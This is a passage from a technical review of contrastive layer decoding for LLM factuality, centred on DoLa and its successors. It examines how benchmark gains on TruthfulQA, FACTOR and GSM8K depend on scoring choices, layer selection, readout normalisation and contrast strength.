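| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 22.7 → 34.3 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

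(Each cell gives the percentage with ordinary decoding and then with DoLa.)

Most scores improved, but by very different amounts. On MC1, only the smallest model gained much. The 13B model gained 0.6 points, or about five questions, and the 33B model lost about ten questions. MC2 rose by 13 to 23 points. The four models' MC2 scores differed by up to 9 points without DoLa but are nearly the same with it, so part of the increase may come from the scoring.

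When the models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, a fine-tuned GPT-3 judged whether each answer was truthful and informative. DoLa improved the combined score by 12 to 17 points. In LLaMA-33B, much of this came from fewer refusals. With ordinary decoding, the model answered 38% of the questions with "I have no comment", an answer that counts as truthful but uninformative. DoLa reduced this to 8%, and the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. LLaMA-7B is better evidence that DoLa makes answers more truthful, because it rarely refused and its share of truthful answers rose from 30.4% to 42.1%. In one example, DoLa corrected LLaMA-33B's answer for when the Declaration of Independence was signed from July 4 to August 2, 1776.

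In GPT-2 Medium, DoLa lowered accuracy on FACTOR News from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues suggest that small models contain too little knowledge for their layers to differ usefully. But Gera and colleagues improved LAMBADA accuracy in the same model using trained heads, so DoLa's untrained readout is at least as plausible a cause as the model's size.

### What raised the multiple-choice scores

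In a multiple-choice test, each answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. A single token that fails the plausibility constraint would normally give the whole answer a score of minus infinity. Chuang and colleagues used −1000 instead, and Das and colleagues later copied this. Typical token scores are only a few nats, so an answer with one failing token still loses to any answer with none, however likely its other tokens are.

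Heavy masking can raise MC2 while making the rankings worse. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) repeated the TruthfulQA experiment on ten models and varied α. In Llama-2-7B, raising α from 0 (no masking) to 0.9 increased MC2 from 43.9% to 51.3% but reduced MC1 from 28.9% to 24.0% and MC3 from 20.7% to 16.9%. In Qwen2-72B, MC2 fell from 57.7% to 44.8%. At α = 0.9, all ten models had an MC2 between 44% and 56%. This could happen if heavy masking makes the winning answer nearly arbitrary, since an arbitrary winner is often true when there are several true and several false options.

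Masking probably did not produce DoLa's published gains, however. With a softmax applied, Da Silva and colleagues measured an MC2 of 52.0% for LLaMA-7B at α = 0 and 44.1% at α = 0.1. Chuang and colleagues report 52.2% for their run with a softmax. The close match to the α = 0 result suggests that Chuang and colleagues masked few or no tokens in their multiple-choice runs, even though their paper gives α as 0.1.

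Leaving out the softmax had a larger effect. Chuang and colleagues disclose in an appendix that they skipped it only for the TruthfulQA multiple-choice test, because the scores were higher without it. The published MC2 of 63.8% comes from this version. Da Silva and colleagues showed why the step matters by removing the contrast. They shifted the final layer's logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and summed them without a softmax.

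| Scoring method for LLaMA-7B | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.7% | 40.6% | 19.2% |
| DoLa with softmax | 31.8% | 52.0% | 28.0% |
| DoLa without softmax | 31.6% | 61.8% | 30.1% |
| Final layer only, plus 20 per token | 31.8% | 61.5% | 30.0% |

The method in the last row uses no earlier layer, yet it almost exactly matches DoLa without a softmax. If every token adds a positive amount to the score, longer answers get higher totals, and in TruthfulQA the longest answer is often true.

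Da Silva and colleagues attribute the length bias to DoLa's scores all being positive. This can be true of the tokens in sensible answers, but not of the whole vocabulary, because two distributions that each add up to one can't have one above the other everywhere. In the extreme case, the early layer is completely flat, so each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA's vocabulary has a log-probability of −10.4, and subtracting it adds 10.4 to every token's score. Suppose a false answer has 5 tokens and an ordinary log-probability of −7.5, while a true one has 12 tokens and −14.4. The false answer scores higher under ordinary scoring. After the subtraction, without a softmax, the totals become 44 and 110, and the true answer scores higher only because it is longer. A softmax removes the constant and restores the original order.

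Some of the improvement in LLaMA-7B does not depend on this bias. With a softmax, DoLa still added 11 points to MC2 and 6 to MC1, and it raised accuracy on FACTOR News from 58.5% to 62.5%. Most of the newer models that Da Silva and colleagues tested gained little or nothing, though. The bias also does not affect the written answers to TruthfulQA, because generating an answer does not involve summing scores over answers of different lengths.

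Later papers don't always compare against the same version of DoLa. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) lists an MC2 of 52.21% for DoLa in LLaMA-7B, while Das and colleagues list 63.8%. MC2 also depends on the scale of the scores, because it exponentiates them. *CHAIR* multiplies its scores by 300 before computing MC2, and notes that this has no effect on MC1 or MC3. A method can therefore gain several points of MC2 without changing how it ranks the answers.

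In a January 2025 post, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, TruthfulQA's creators considered a separate weakness in the multiple-choice format. They built a corrected version, found that models performed very similarly on both versions, and concluded that past results were probably valid. Their comparison addresses whether models exploit the format, so it doesn't rule out a length bias that a decoding method adds.

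*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) found another misleading gain, this time in models that answer questions about images. It applied the plausibility constraint alone, with no contrast, and matched the results of several contrastive methods. Those methods used random sampling, and the constraint made the sampling behave almost like greedy decoding. This effect can't explain DoLa's gains on written TruthfulQA answers, StrategyQA or GSM8K, where Chuang and colleagues decoded greedily. It may have contributed to their chatbot results, which used sampling.

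### A selection rule that depends on the final layer

DoLa compares every candidate with the final layer, the one whose mistakes it is meant to correct. If the final layer favours a wrong token, the most divergent candidate may be the one that gives that token the least probability, and subtracting it makes the error worse. Suppose that the final layer strongly prefers "Seattle":

| Layer | Seattle | Olympia | Tacoma | Divergence from final layer | Entropy | Ratio for Seattle | Ratio for Olympia |
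|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 4.00 | 0.38 |
| 28 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 1.07 | 3.00 |
| 32 (final) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | – | 0.61 | – | – |

DoLa selects layer 18 and keeps the wrong answer. Layer 28 would have corrected it, because that layer also favours "Seattle" but gives "Olympia" much less probability than the final layer does. (If the final layer had given "Seattle" 0.95, the constraint would have kept the wrong answer with either baseline.)

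In practice, the dynamic rule also often selects the same layer. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) reports that DoLa selected layer 16, the shallowest candidate in the range, more than 80% of the time in LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA. Chuang and colleagues had already found that always subtracting layer 30 worked better on this test, with an MC1 of 34.5% and an MC3 of 40.0%, compared with 32.2% and 32.1% for the dynamic rule. A fixed layer also did better in seven of eight comparisons on FACTOR.

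The dynamic rule did beat a fixed layer in all four models on StrategyQA and in three of four on GSM8K. The best fixed layer is also unstable, since it was layer 10 on one sample of GSM8K problems and layer 2 on another. Finding it takes 16 to 40 validation runs, while choosing DoLa's candidate range takes only two to four. The range still matters, since the upper layers worked best on TruthfulQA and the lower ones on the other benchmarks.

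On FACTOR, choosing a layer at random lowered accuracy below ordinary decoding in the three larger models, by more than 7 points in LLaMA-13B. But in LLaMA-7B, it improved accuracy by 1.0 to 1.7 points, up to nearly half of DoLa's gain.

### Entropy and extrapolation

Das and colleagues choose the baseline layer by its own entropy, so the choice doesn't depend on the final layer. They use the layer with the lowest entropy for open-ended questions, such as those in TruthfulQA, and the layer with the highest entropy for factual ones. In the last example, the lowest-entropy rule would select layer 28 and correct the answer. A flat baseline can't demote a wrong token that the final layer favours, which may be why a sharper baseline helped on TruthfulQA, even though Qiu and colleagues wanted a flatter one for retrieval.

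Their second change addresses the opposite problem from Qiu and colleagues'. They argue that the final layer is sometimes too uncertain, as if the model had run out of layers before settling on the answer. In their example, the final layer isn't confident enough in the right answer, "Arizona", and contrasting it with a lower layer produces "Florida". Adding real layers would be expensive, so they extend the trend from the existing ones:

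1. Compare how much the distribution changed between the last two layers with how much it changed one layer earlier. Continue only if the two differ by more than a set threshold.
2. Take the most probable tokens and keep those whose probability rises or falls steadily over the last ten or so layers.
3. Fit a straight line to each of these probabilities and read off its value at an imaginary layer beyond the last.
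4. Rescale the results so that these tokens remain the most probable ones, though possibly in a different order, and then subtract the selected baseline.

For the 60-layer LLaMA-33B, they fit the line to layers 51 to 60 and extend it to layer 65. Suppose one token rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.28 over those ten layers, while another falls steadily from 0.50 to 0.32. At layer 65, the lines reach 0.38 and 0.22, so the first token ranks above the second before any subtraction.

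Most of the benefit came from combining the two changes. With LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, the entropy rule alone scored 32.7% on MC1 and 30.2% on MC3, about the same as DoLa. Extrapolation alone, with no contrast, scored 26.8% and 23.5%, slightly better than ordinary decoding. Together they reached 36.1% and 37.0%. MC2 stayed at DoLa's level. The comparison uses DoLa's results without a softmax, so the MC1 and MC3 scores probably include the length bias too. This bias is less of a concern for the written answers, where the combined method beat DoLa by 1.2 to 2.4 points. On GSM8K, LLaMA-33B improved from DoLa's 35.5% to 38.4%, but LLaMA-7B gained only half a point.

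Extrapolation strengthens any trend, including one toward a wrong answer. Das and colleagues themselves describe the upper layers as overconfident on TruthfulQA, meaning that the model becomes sure of wrong answers in those layers. In Huang and colleagues' curves, confidence rose as steeply for wrong answers as for right ones, which suggests that a steady rise is weak evidence of correctness. Performance dropped quickly when the imaginary layer was too far beyond the last one. Extrapolating every token instead of only the steadily changing ones cut MC1 from 36.1% to 30.5%.

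The regressions take little compute, but the method has more settings to choose, including a threshold, the layers to fit and the distance to extrapolate. Someone must also decide whether each question is open-ended or factual. Das and colleagues did this by assigning each dataset to one type, which isn't possible for a system that receives mixed questions. *DeLTa* (2025), a later method, also predicts how the logits will continue to change across layers. Its experiments compare it with DoLa using both the lower and the upper half of the layers, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a good range for DoLa.

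### Attention

Sakai and colleagues kept DoLa's scoring and changed only how it selects the layer. Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which assign weights to the earlier tokens when the model updates its hidden state. Each head's weights sum to one, so averaging them over all heads gives a distribution over positions in the text rather than words in the vocabulary. The paper tests three rules, which select the layer whose attention diverges most from the final layer's, the layer with the most spread-out attention, or the layer with the most concentrated attention.

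The table compares these rules and the entropy rule with DoLa on TruthfulQA, using LLaMA-7B. The DoLa scores differ because Sakai and colleagues reran DoLa, while Das and colleagues used the published figures.

| Selection rule | MC1 | MC3 | DoLa's MC1 | DoLa's MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output entropy | 32.7% | 30.2% | 32.2% | 32.1% |
| Lowest output entropy, with extrapolation | 36.1% | 37.0% | 32.2% | 32.1% |
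| Most divergent attention | 34.1% | 29.3% | 34.6% | 30.5% |
| Most spread-out attention | 34.0% | 28.8% | 34.6% | 30.5% |
| Most concentrated attention | 33.4% | 36.5% | 34.6% | 30.5% |

Only the last attention rule differs much from DoLa. It mostly selected layers 22 to 30, much later than DoLa's usual layer 16. Since a fixed baseline at layer 30 also did well on this test, the rule may work mainly by selecting later layers, with attention adding little. A single attention head gave an even higher MC3 of 38.4%, but the researchers chose that head using TruthfulQA itself. The head ranked first in three of five random samples of 100 questions.

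The choice of rule made almost no difference in four of the six newer models. The exceptions were Phi-2, where MC3 ranged from 28.2% to 34.8%, and Gemma-2-2B, where MC1 ranged from 28.3% to 34.3%. All four rules, including DoLa's, gave Mistral-7B an MC1 of about 35%, an MC2 of about 56% and an MC3 of about 30%, compared with 31%, 48% and 26% for ordinary decoding. Da Silva and colleagues found no such gain from DoLa in the same model when they applied a softmax. Sakai and colleagues followed DoLa's evaluation procedure, so a length bias is a likely explanation for the gain. It would raise the scores by a similar amount whichever layer the rule selected, particularly if all the candidates had nearly flat readouts.

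On FACTOR, all four rules improved LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B but reduced LLaMA-65B's accuracy on the Wikipedia questions. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the news questions fell from 67.7% with ordinary decoding to between 44.0% and 52.7%. A better way of choosing the layer did not prevent these losses.

None of the rules slows decoding much, because each runs the model only once per step. Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa increased decoding time by 1% to 8%. Sakai and colleagues measured a 24% increase for DoLa on LLaMA-7B, compared with 27% for attention divergence and 15% to 20% for the two attention-entropy rules, which don't have to compute a vocabulary distribution for every candidate layer.

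## Checking that the intermediate layer carries information

A flatter baseline makes false positives less likely, but a baseline that is too flat has no effect. In the extreme case, the baseline is uniform over a vocabulary of V tokens. Subtracting it adds β log V to every token's score, so the ranking stays the same at any strength β. Qiu and colleagues' rule may favour layers that are too flat, because it selects the candidate layer with the highest entropy.

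A nearly uniform baseline can only reorder tokens whose probabilities are already close. If the baseline's highest and lowest logits differ by s nats, no two tokens have a baseline gap larger than s. By the earlier gap condition, the plain log-ratio can then swap two tokens only if their scored probabilities differ by a factor of less than e^s. With the weighted score, the factor must be less than e^(sβ/(1 + β)).

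| Baseline spread s, in nats | Limit with plain log-ratio | Limit at β = 1 | Limit at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2.3 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 148 | 12 | 2.7 |

The predictions from the layers Qiu and colleagues selected in Llama-2-7B can't have been uniform, because subtracting them greatly improved accuracy, and subtracting a uniform baseline would have changed nothing. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, where the contrast made little difference, the baseline could still have carried almost no information.

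### DoLa's early exit

*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the entropy of DoLa's early-exit readout with that of the full model's output on 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The full model's entropy averaged 1.37 nats and the early exit's averaged 11.75. The maximum possible entropy for the model's 128,256-token vocabulary is 11.76 nats, so the early exit's distribution was almost uniform.

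When entropy is near its maximum, it falls short by roughly half the variance of the logits. A shortfall of 0.012 nats therefore implies a standard deviation of about 0.15 nats, and the logits of two tokens picked at random would typically differ by about 0.2. DoLa uses the plain log-ratio, so a difference of that size can reverse the ranking of two tokens only if their final probabilities are within a factor of about 1.2.

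The small differences that remained had little to do with the final prediction. On average, the full model's 25 most probable tokens and the early exit's top 25 had only 0.43 tokens in common. Random selection would give 0.005, so the readout was not pure noise, but an average of 0.43 means that at least 57% of the prompts had no overlap.

DoLa tends to pick layers with nearly uniform output distributions because it selects the candidate that differs most from the final layer. If the final layer puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, its Jensen-Shannon divergence from a uniform distribution over 128,256 tokens is almost log 2, the maximum. Yu and colleagues found that on the TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions, DoLa consistently chose the first candidate layer, which was layer 16 when the candidates were the upper half of the stack and layer 0 when they were the lower half.

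### A missing normalisation

Some of this flatness may come from the code rather than the model. Several papers apply the final normalisation to an intermediate layer before the output head, including Luo and Specia's *Tuning Language Models by Mixture-of-Depths Ensemble* (2024) and *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). *LLM Microscope* (2025) and Qiu and colleagues give formulas without this step. Chuang and colleagues' formula for DoLa also omits it, but does so even for the final layer, where the model always applies it, so the formula doesn't show whether DoLa normalises intermediate layers.

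Yu and colleagues ran DoLa's generation tests with Hugging Face's implementation. The version that Hugging Face now distributes applies the normalisation before computing the final layer's logits, but passes the intermediate hidden states to the output head without it.

In Llama models, the final normalisation divides the hidden state by its size (the root mean square of its numbers) and then multiplies each number by a learned weight. Hidden states usually grow with depth, so without the division an earlier layer produces much smaller logits. Suppose a normalised readout gives one token a logit of 14 and every other token a logit of 0, so that the token has a probability of 0.90 and the entropy is 1.45 nats. If the hidden state is only a twentieth of the standard size and the code skips the division, the logit falls to 0.7. The token's probability then drops to 0.000016 and the entropy rises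 to 11.76 nats, so the layer wrongly appears to carry almost no information.

Rescaling can't explain the low overlap, however, because dividing all the logits by the same number preserves their order, and only the learned weights can change which tokens rank highest. The overlap of 0.43 is therefore better evidence than the entropy that the readout contained little of the final prediction. Huang and colleagues did apply the normalisation, and the margin in Mistral-7B still stayed small until the late layers. A normalised readout of DoLa's chosen layer would show how much of the flatness is due to the code.

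### Skipping layers instead of stopping early

Yu and colleagues avoid the early-exit readout by using the same model with a few layers removed as their baseline. The hidden state skips those layers, passes through all the others, and reaches the output head after the final normalisation, as usual. When they skipped eight layers after DoLa's exit point, the baseline's entropy averaged 2.27 nats, and an average of 15.5 of its top 25 tokens matched the full model's. A complete match would be no more useful than no match, because the contrast between identical distributions is zero.

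The full method chooses the layers once, before decoding:

1. Select half of the layers by repeatedly removing the one whose loss least increases perplexity on ordinary web text.
2. Remove each of the selected layers on its own and measure the model's MC1 score on TruthfulQA.
3. Skip the layers whose removal lowers MC1 most. For the 32-layer model, Yu and colleagues skipped between three and eight.

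The first step keeps the baseline fluent and the others make it less truthful, so its errors should resemble those the contrast is meant to remove. At each decoding step, the full and reduced models run together in one batch. The method applies the plausibility constraint with α = 0.1 and subtracts the baseline's log-probabilities, weighted by 1.0 to 1.5 on TruthfulQA and 0.1 to 0.3 on the other question-answering tests.

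These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as percentages:

| Test | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 88.86 | 79.11 | 92.78 |
| TruthfulQA, informative answers | 42.03 | 66.46 | 85.19 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 38.61 | 38.73 | 42.78 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 67.00 | 67.29 | 67.49 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 36.98 | 37.34 | 37.62 |
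| StrategyQA | 75.41 | 73.41 | 76.55 |
| GSM8K | 77.18 | 78.17 | 81.43 |

DoLa's drop in truthfulness is closely linked to its rise in informativeness. The model is prompted to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain, and such refusals again count as truthful but uninformative. If every uninformative answer was truthful, 73% of the informative answers were true with ordinary decoding and 69% with DoLa. Most of the lost truthfulness would then come from answering more questions, and the rest from answering less accurately.

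If DoLa's baseline was nearly uniform, the repetition penalty may explain why DoLa changed so many answers. In Hugging Face's library, the penalty divides the positive score of any token that has already appeared by 1.2, including tokens in the prompt, such as those in "I have no comment". Subtracting a uniform baseline adds 11.76 to every log-probability, which makes the scores of plausible tokens positive. A token from the prompt with a probability of 0.80 then scores 11.54, or 9.62 after the penalty. A new token with a probability of 0.12 scores 9.64 and ranks higher. If ordinary decoding ran without the penalty, DoLa could have produced fewer refusals even with a baseline that carried no information.

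PruneCD's TruthfulQA results also call for some caution. The model often wrote "I have no comment" and then explained why, which the judges counted as both truthful and informative. TruthfulQA has only one set of questions, so those used to choose the layers were probably also in the test. In the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, PruneCD lowered truthfulness from 73.42% to 66.46%, although DoLa lowered it further, to 57.34%.

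The gain on TriviaQA is about 55 of 11,313 questions, and Yu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each benchmark. The GSM8K result is the most convincing. With the number of skipped layers chosen on TruthfulQA and a weight of 0.2 for every task, PruneCD still improved the three Llama models' GSM8K scores by 4.3, 3.5 and 2.1 points. Under a similar restriction, DoLa changed them by +1.0, −1.4 and −0.2 points. The methods differ in contrast strength as well as baseline, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the baseline.

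### Readouts in the wrong language

Stopping early can also produce a readout in the wrong language. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping*, read out every layer of Mistral-7B while it solved mathematical problems in Chinese. Where the final layer predicted a Chinese character, all but the last few layers mostly favoured English tokens. Subtracting such a readout lowers the scores of English words that were not serious candidates. The Chinese candidates all have low probabilities in the readout, and the differences between those probabilities are unreliable.

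Zhu and colleagues also solved this by skipping a block of about an eighth of the layers and running all the layers above it, including those that convert the prediction into the target language. They chose the block either at random from the lower half or where the readout's entropy changed sharply. They tested both methods on MGSM, which has 250 math problems in each of 11 languages.

| Model | No contrast | DoLa | Random block | Entropy-based block |
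|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5% | 24.9% | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| Deepseek-7B | 10.3% | 5.8% | 11.8% | 12.0% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 14.6% | 14.8% | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 38.5% | 37.9% | 42.7% | 40.7% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 15.5% | 15.7% | 17.5% | 17.7% |

An ablation in Mistral-7B shows that the baseline needs the layers above the skipped block. When it skipped those too, accuracy fell to 24.3% for the random version and 22.9% for the entropy-based version, and the benefit disappeared. (The paper reports 26.7% for the random version, but its eleven scores average 24.3%.) The position of the block also mattered. Across five languages, skipping layers 8 to 11 gave 39.0%, while skipping layers 24 to 27 gave 33.9%, about the same as no contrast.

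Language mismatch can't be the whole problem, because the same pattern appears in English. In Deepseek-7B, DoLa lowered the average on three English reasoning tests from 17.1% to 10.6%, while the entropy-based block raised it to 20.8%. Yu and colleagues later compared their choice of layers with Zhu and colleagues' on English questions, using the same strength and number of skipped layers. On TriviaQA, Yu and colleagues' choice scored only 0.1 points higher in the 8B model and 0.8 points higher in the 1B model. Running the model to the end may therefore matter more than exactly which layers it skips.

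### Learned readouts

Another fix is to keep the early exit but train a better readout for it. Ordinary training optimises the final layer's predictions, so earlier hidden states need not suit the output head. *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025), which adapts DoLa to T5, warns that for this reason T5's intermediate layers may not give coherent distributions when read out.

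The tuned lens, introduced by Belrose and colleagues, trains a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer and leaves the model itself unchanged:

p_ℓ(y) = softmax(W · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The tuned lens applies a learned map to the intermediate layer's hidden state, trained to bring the resulting distribution as close as possible to the final layer's. The map can correct both the direction and the size of the hidden state, whereas adding the missing division corrects only the size. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gives interpretable predictions before layer 21, but the plain readout does not.

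For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the tuned lens needs about 16.8 million weights per layer. Luo and Specia use a smaller version that trains a separate normalisation for each late layer, with only a few thousand weights, and also trains its predictions to be closer to the final layer's. They add the layers' logits together instead of contrasting them, so their results don't show whether these normalisations would improve a baseline for contrastive decoding.

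Tuned lenses don't always improve on the plain readout. *LatentLens* (2026) trained them on the image positions of models that process both images and text. The share of interpretable tokens was 1.8 points higher than with the plain readout in one model and lower in three others.

Matching the final layer is also an awkward training goal for a baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that the tuned lens can hide intermediate steps and produce predictions that resemble the final output. In a layer contrast, this resemblance leaves a smaller difference between the layers. In retrieval, it could restore the peak that Qiu and colleagues wanted to avoid. Gera and colleagues' improvement on LAMBADA with trained output heads is the closest evidence that a learned readout can help.

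### What intermediate readouts contain

Even a good readout can only recover what the layer has computed so far. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models as they continued Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third at the final layer. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions. Subtracting such a readout would penalise common words regardless of the question.

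A learned readout could produce this pattern by itself, because b_ℓ can store the average token frequencies. Gupta and colleagues tested this by cutting the influence of "the" on the lens's training by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers, which suggests that the hidden states favour frequent tokens. With the plain readout, tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominated the early layers. They attribute this to the readout failing, so that its top predictions come mostly from the largest group of tokens. The choice of readout can therefore change whether the contrast penalises frequent or less frequent tokens.

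Facts appear much later. In Llama-3-8B, correct one-token answers reached the top ranks at about layer 20, and the first token of longer answers at about layer 25. DoLa usually uses layer 16, which is earlier than both, so the readout there may not yet contain the competing answers that the contrast is meant to separate. Multiple-choice questions suit the method better, because the valid options reach the top ranks in the first half of the layers, and the later layers determine which one ranks highest.

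Intermediate readouts do not generally contain better answers than the final logits. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an object was in a picture, then trained classifiers to predict properties of the picture, such as the object's colour, from the models' hidden states or logits. The most predictive hidden state was consistently at an intermediate layer, but intermediate logits from the tuned lens almost always predicted these properties significantly worse than the final logits did.

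In Qwen3-VL-8B, the "yes" and "no" logits from all the layers together predicted the object's colour with 62% accuracy, compared with 14% for the final layer's two logits and 12% for guessing. But an equal number of logits from the final layer alone reached 85%. These tests concern image properties, so they are only indirect evidence about next-token predictions. Still, they give no reason to expect an intermediate readout to be more accurate than the final one, so a contrast between the two has to rely on the intermediate readout's errors being useful.

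### A short check

Four measurements on a few hundred ordinary prompts would reveal an empty baseline before anyone runs a benchmark.

| Measurement | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Entropy | A value within a few hundredths of a nat of log V means that the readout is almost uniform. |
| Overlap | Compare the top k tokens with the scored distribution's. Chance gives k²/V, and identical lists give k. Values near either end are warning signs. |
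| Spread | Measure the baseline's log-probability gaps between tokens that pass the plausibility constraint. The contrast can change a choice only if these gaps are large enough to meet the gap condition. |
| Normalisation | Apply the readout code to the last layer's hidden state, taken before the final normalisation. The result should match the model's own logits. |

The normalisation test should come first, because a normalisation failure distorts the entropy and the spread. Overlap needs to be measured on actual tokens, not just inferred from similar hidden states. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) measures both and treats similar hidden states as necessary but not sufficient for stopping early.

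## Setting the strength of the contrast and deciding when to apply it

A baseline that passes all these checks can still cause errors if the method subtracts too much of it or applies the contrast where the model was already right. The contrast strength β and the baseline's temperature control how much the method subtracts. Some newer methods also decide whether to subtract the baseline for each token.

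### Contrast strength

Suppose that one token leads another by G_scored nats in the scored distribution and by G_baseline nats in the baseline. With the contrast, its lead becomes

G_scored + β · (G_scored − G_baseline)

The two distributions determine whether the leading token's lead grows or shrinks, and β determines by how much. If the baseline favours the leading token more strongly than the scored distribution does, the lead shrinks, and a large enough β reverses it. This is the earlier gap condition in another form, and it applies whether the leading token is right or wrong. In the World Cup example, the lead reverses once β exceeds 0.12, which corrects the answer. In the false-positive example, it reverses once β exceeds 0.22, which replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A β of 0.2 would get both questions right, but 0.25 would get only the World Cup question right.

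Raising β adds reversals of both kinds, so accuracy can rise and then fall. O'Brien and Lewis measured this on GSM8K by subtracting a 1.5-billion-parameter model from four larger ones:

| β | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-30B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no contrast) | 10.7% | 17.0% | 35.2% | 51.0% |
| 0.25 | 11.5% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 57.7% |
| 0.5 | 13.6% | 22.9% | 43.4% | 56.8% |
| 1 | 11.0% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 44.6% |

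Every model gained from a weak contrast, but at β = 1 the largest one scored 6.4 points lower than with ordinary decoding. Even a good setting can reduce some kinds of error and increase others. In 100 problems that O'Brien and Lewis sorted by hand, a β of 0.5 cut missing steps from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21, but raised arithmetic errors from 4 to 8. These counts are small, but all four models were also slightly less accurate on a separate test of plain arithmetic.

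The contrast can be stronger on multiple-choice tests. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, LLaMA-65B scored 84.2% without the contrast, 87.4% at β = 0.5 and 88.0% at β = 1. One likely reason is that the model only ranks the given options, so no stray token can enter the answer. A β tuned on multiple-choice questions may therefore be too high for written answers.

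When the contrast shifts a model towards the wrong answer, no value of β helps, and a larger β shifts it further. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* found such a case in a model answering questions about whether an object is in an image. The baseline was the same model with noise added to the image. On 96.5% of 257 questions that the model wrongly answered "Yes", the contrast pushed it further towards "Yes".

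### Baseline temperature

Dividing the baseline's logits by a temperature T divides all its log-probability gaps by T. In the worked example at β = 0.25, the wrong token wins if its baseline gap is above 14.45 nats, and its gap at the final layer is 16.09. Any T above 16.09 / 14.45, or about 1.11, therefore restores the right token without changing the baseline layer.

Apart from a constant that is the same for every token, the score is now

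s(y) = (1 + β) log p_scored(y) − (β / T) log p_baseline(y)

A fixed T above 1 therefore has the same effect on the ranking as a smaller β. In the example, softening the baseline with T = 1.11 at β = 0.25 is equivalent to lowering β to 0.22.

Papers set the strength of the contrast with either a temperature T or a parameter β. Li and colleagues adjusted the small model's temperature. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) likewise subtracts the baseline's logits with a weight of 1/T, while O'Brien and Lewis replaced the temperature with β. The two forms rank tokens identically when T = (1 + β) / β, so β = 0.25 corresponds to T = 5 and β = 1 to T = 2.

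A sharper baseline is sometimes better. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 for GPT-2, which sharpens the baseline and gives it twice the weight of the scored distribution. No finite β in the weighted score produces a contrast this strong. They wanted to stop the model from repeating itself, and at high temperatures the repetition returned because the nearly uniform baseline no longer penalised it. They could use a sharp baseline partly because the plausibility constraint had already removed implausible tokens.

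### The matched-entropy control

If mild softening can prevent a false positive, an intermediate layer may help only because it is flatter. Its own ranking of the tokens might contribute nothing. The retrieval example with three possible tokens shows how hard it is to tell. Giving the final layer the same entropy as layer 18 takes a temperature of about 11.5, which raises the probability of "Richard" from 0.0001 to 0.21:

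| Baseline | Michael | Jude | Richard | Score of Michael | Score of Jude | Score of Richard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 18 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.19 | −3.21 | −1.83 |
| Final layer, softened | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.21 | −0.20 | −3.20 | −1.84 |

The two baselines are nearly interchangeable here. They would differ if layer 18 ranked the tokens differently from the final layer, because softening never changes the final layer's ranking.

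A researcher could run the same comparison on a benchmark. At each step, they would select the intermediate layer as usual, compute its entropy, and raise the final layer's temperature until its entropy matches. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) proves that a softmax distribution's entropy rises strictly with temperature unless all its logits are equal, so at most one temperature can match the target, and bisection will find it. The researcher would then decode once with each baseline at the same β. If the two baselines scored equally well, flatness would explain the benefit. If the intermediate layer did better, its ranking of the tokens would be contributing something.

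Because the matching temperature would vary from step to step, the control would act like a contrast that weakens whenever the final layer is much more peaked than the intermediate one, rather than like a single lower β. A third run with one tuned temperature would show whether this step-by-step adjustment matters. Recording the gaps between plausible tokens would also help, since two distributions can have equal entropy over the whole vocabulary but very different gaps between the few tokens that compete.

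No study of layer contrast appears to have run this control. Qiu and colleagues compared the highest-entropy layer only with an unsoftened final layer. The unequal strengths they used in Llama-2-7B also don't show which layer had more influence. The highest-entropy layer had about 4.2 times the relative weight, but the two contrasts would have been equally strong if its gaps were about 4.2 times smaller.

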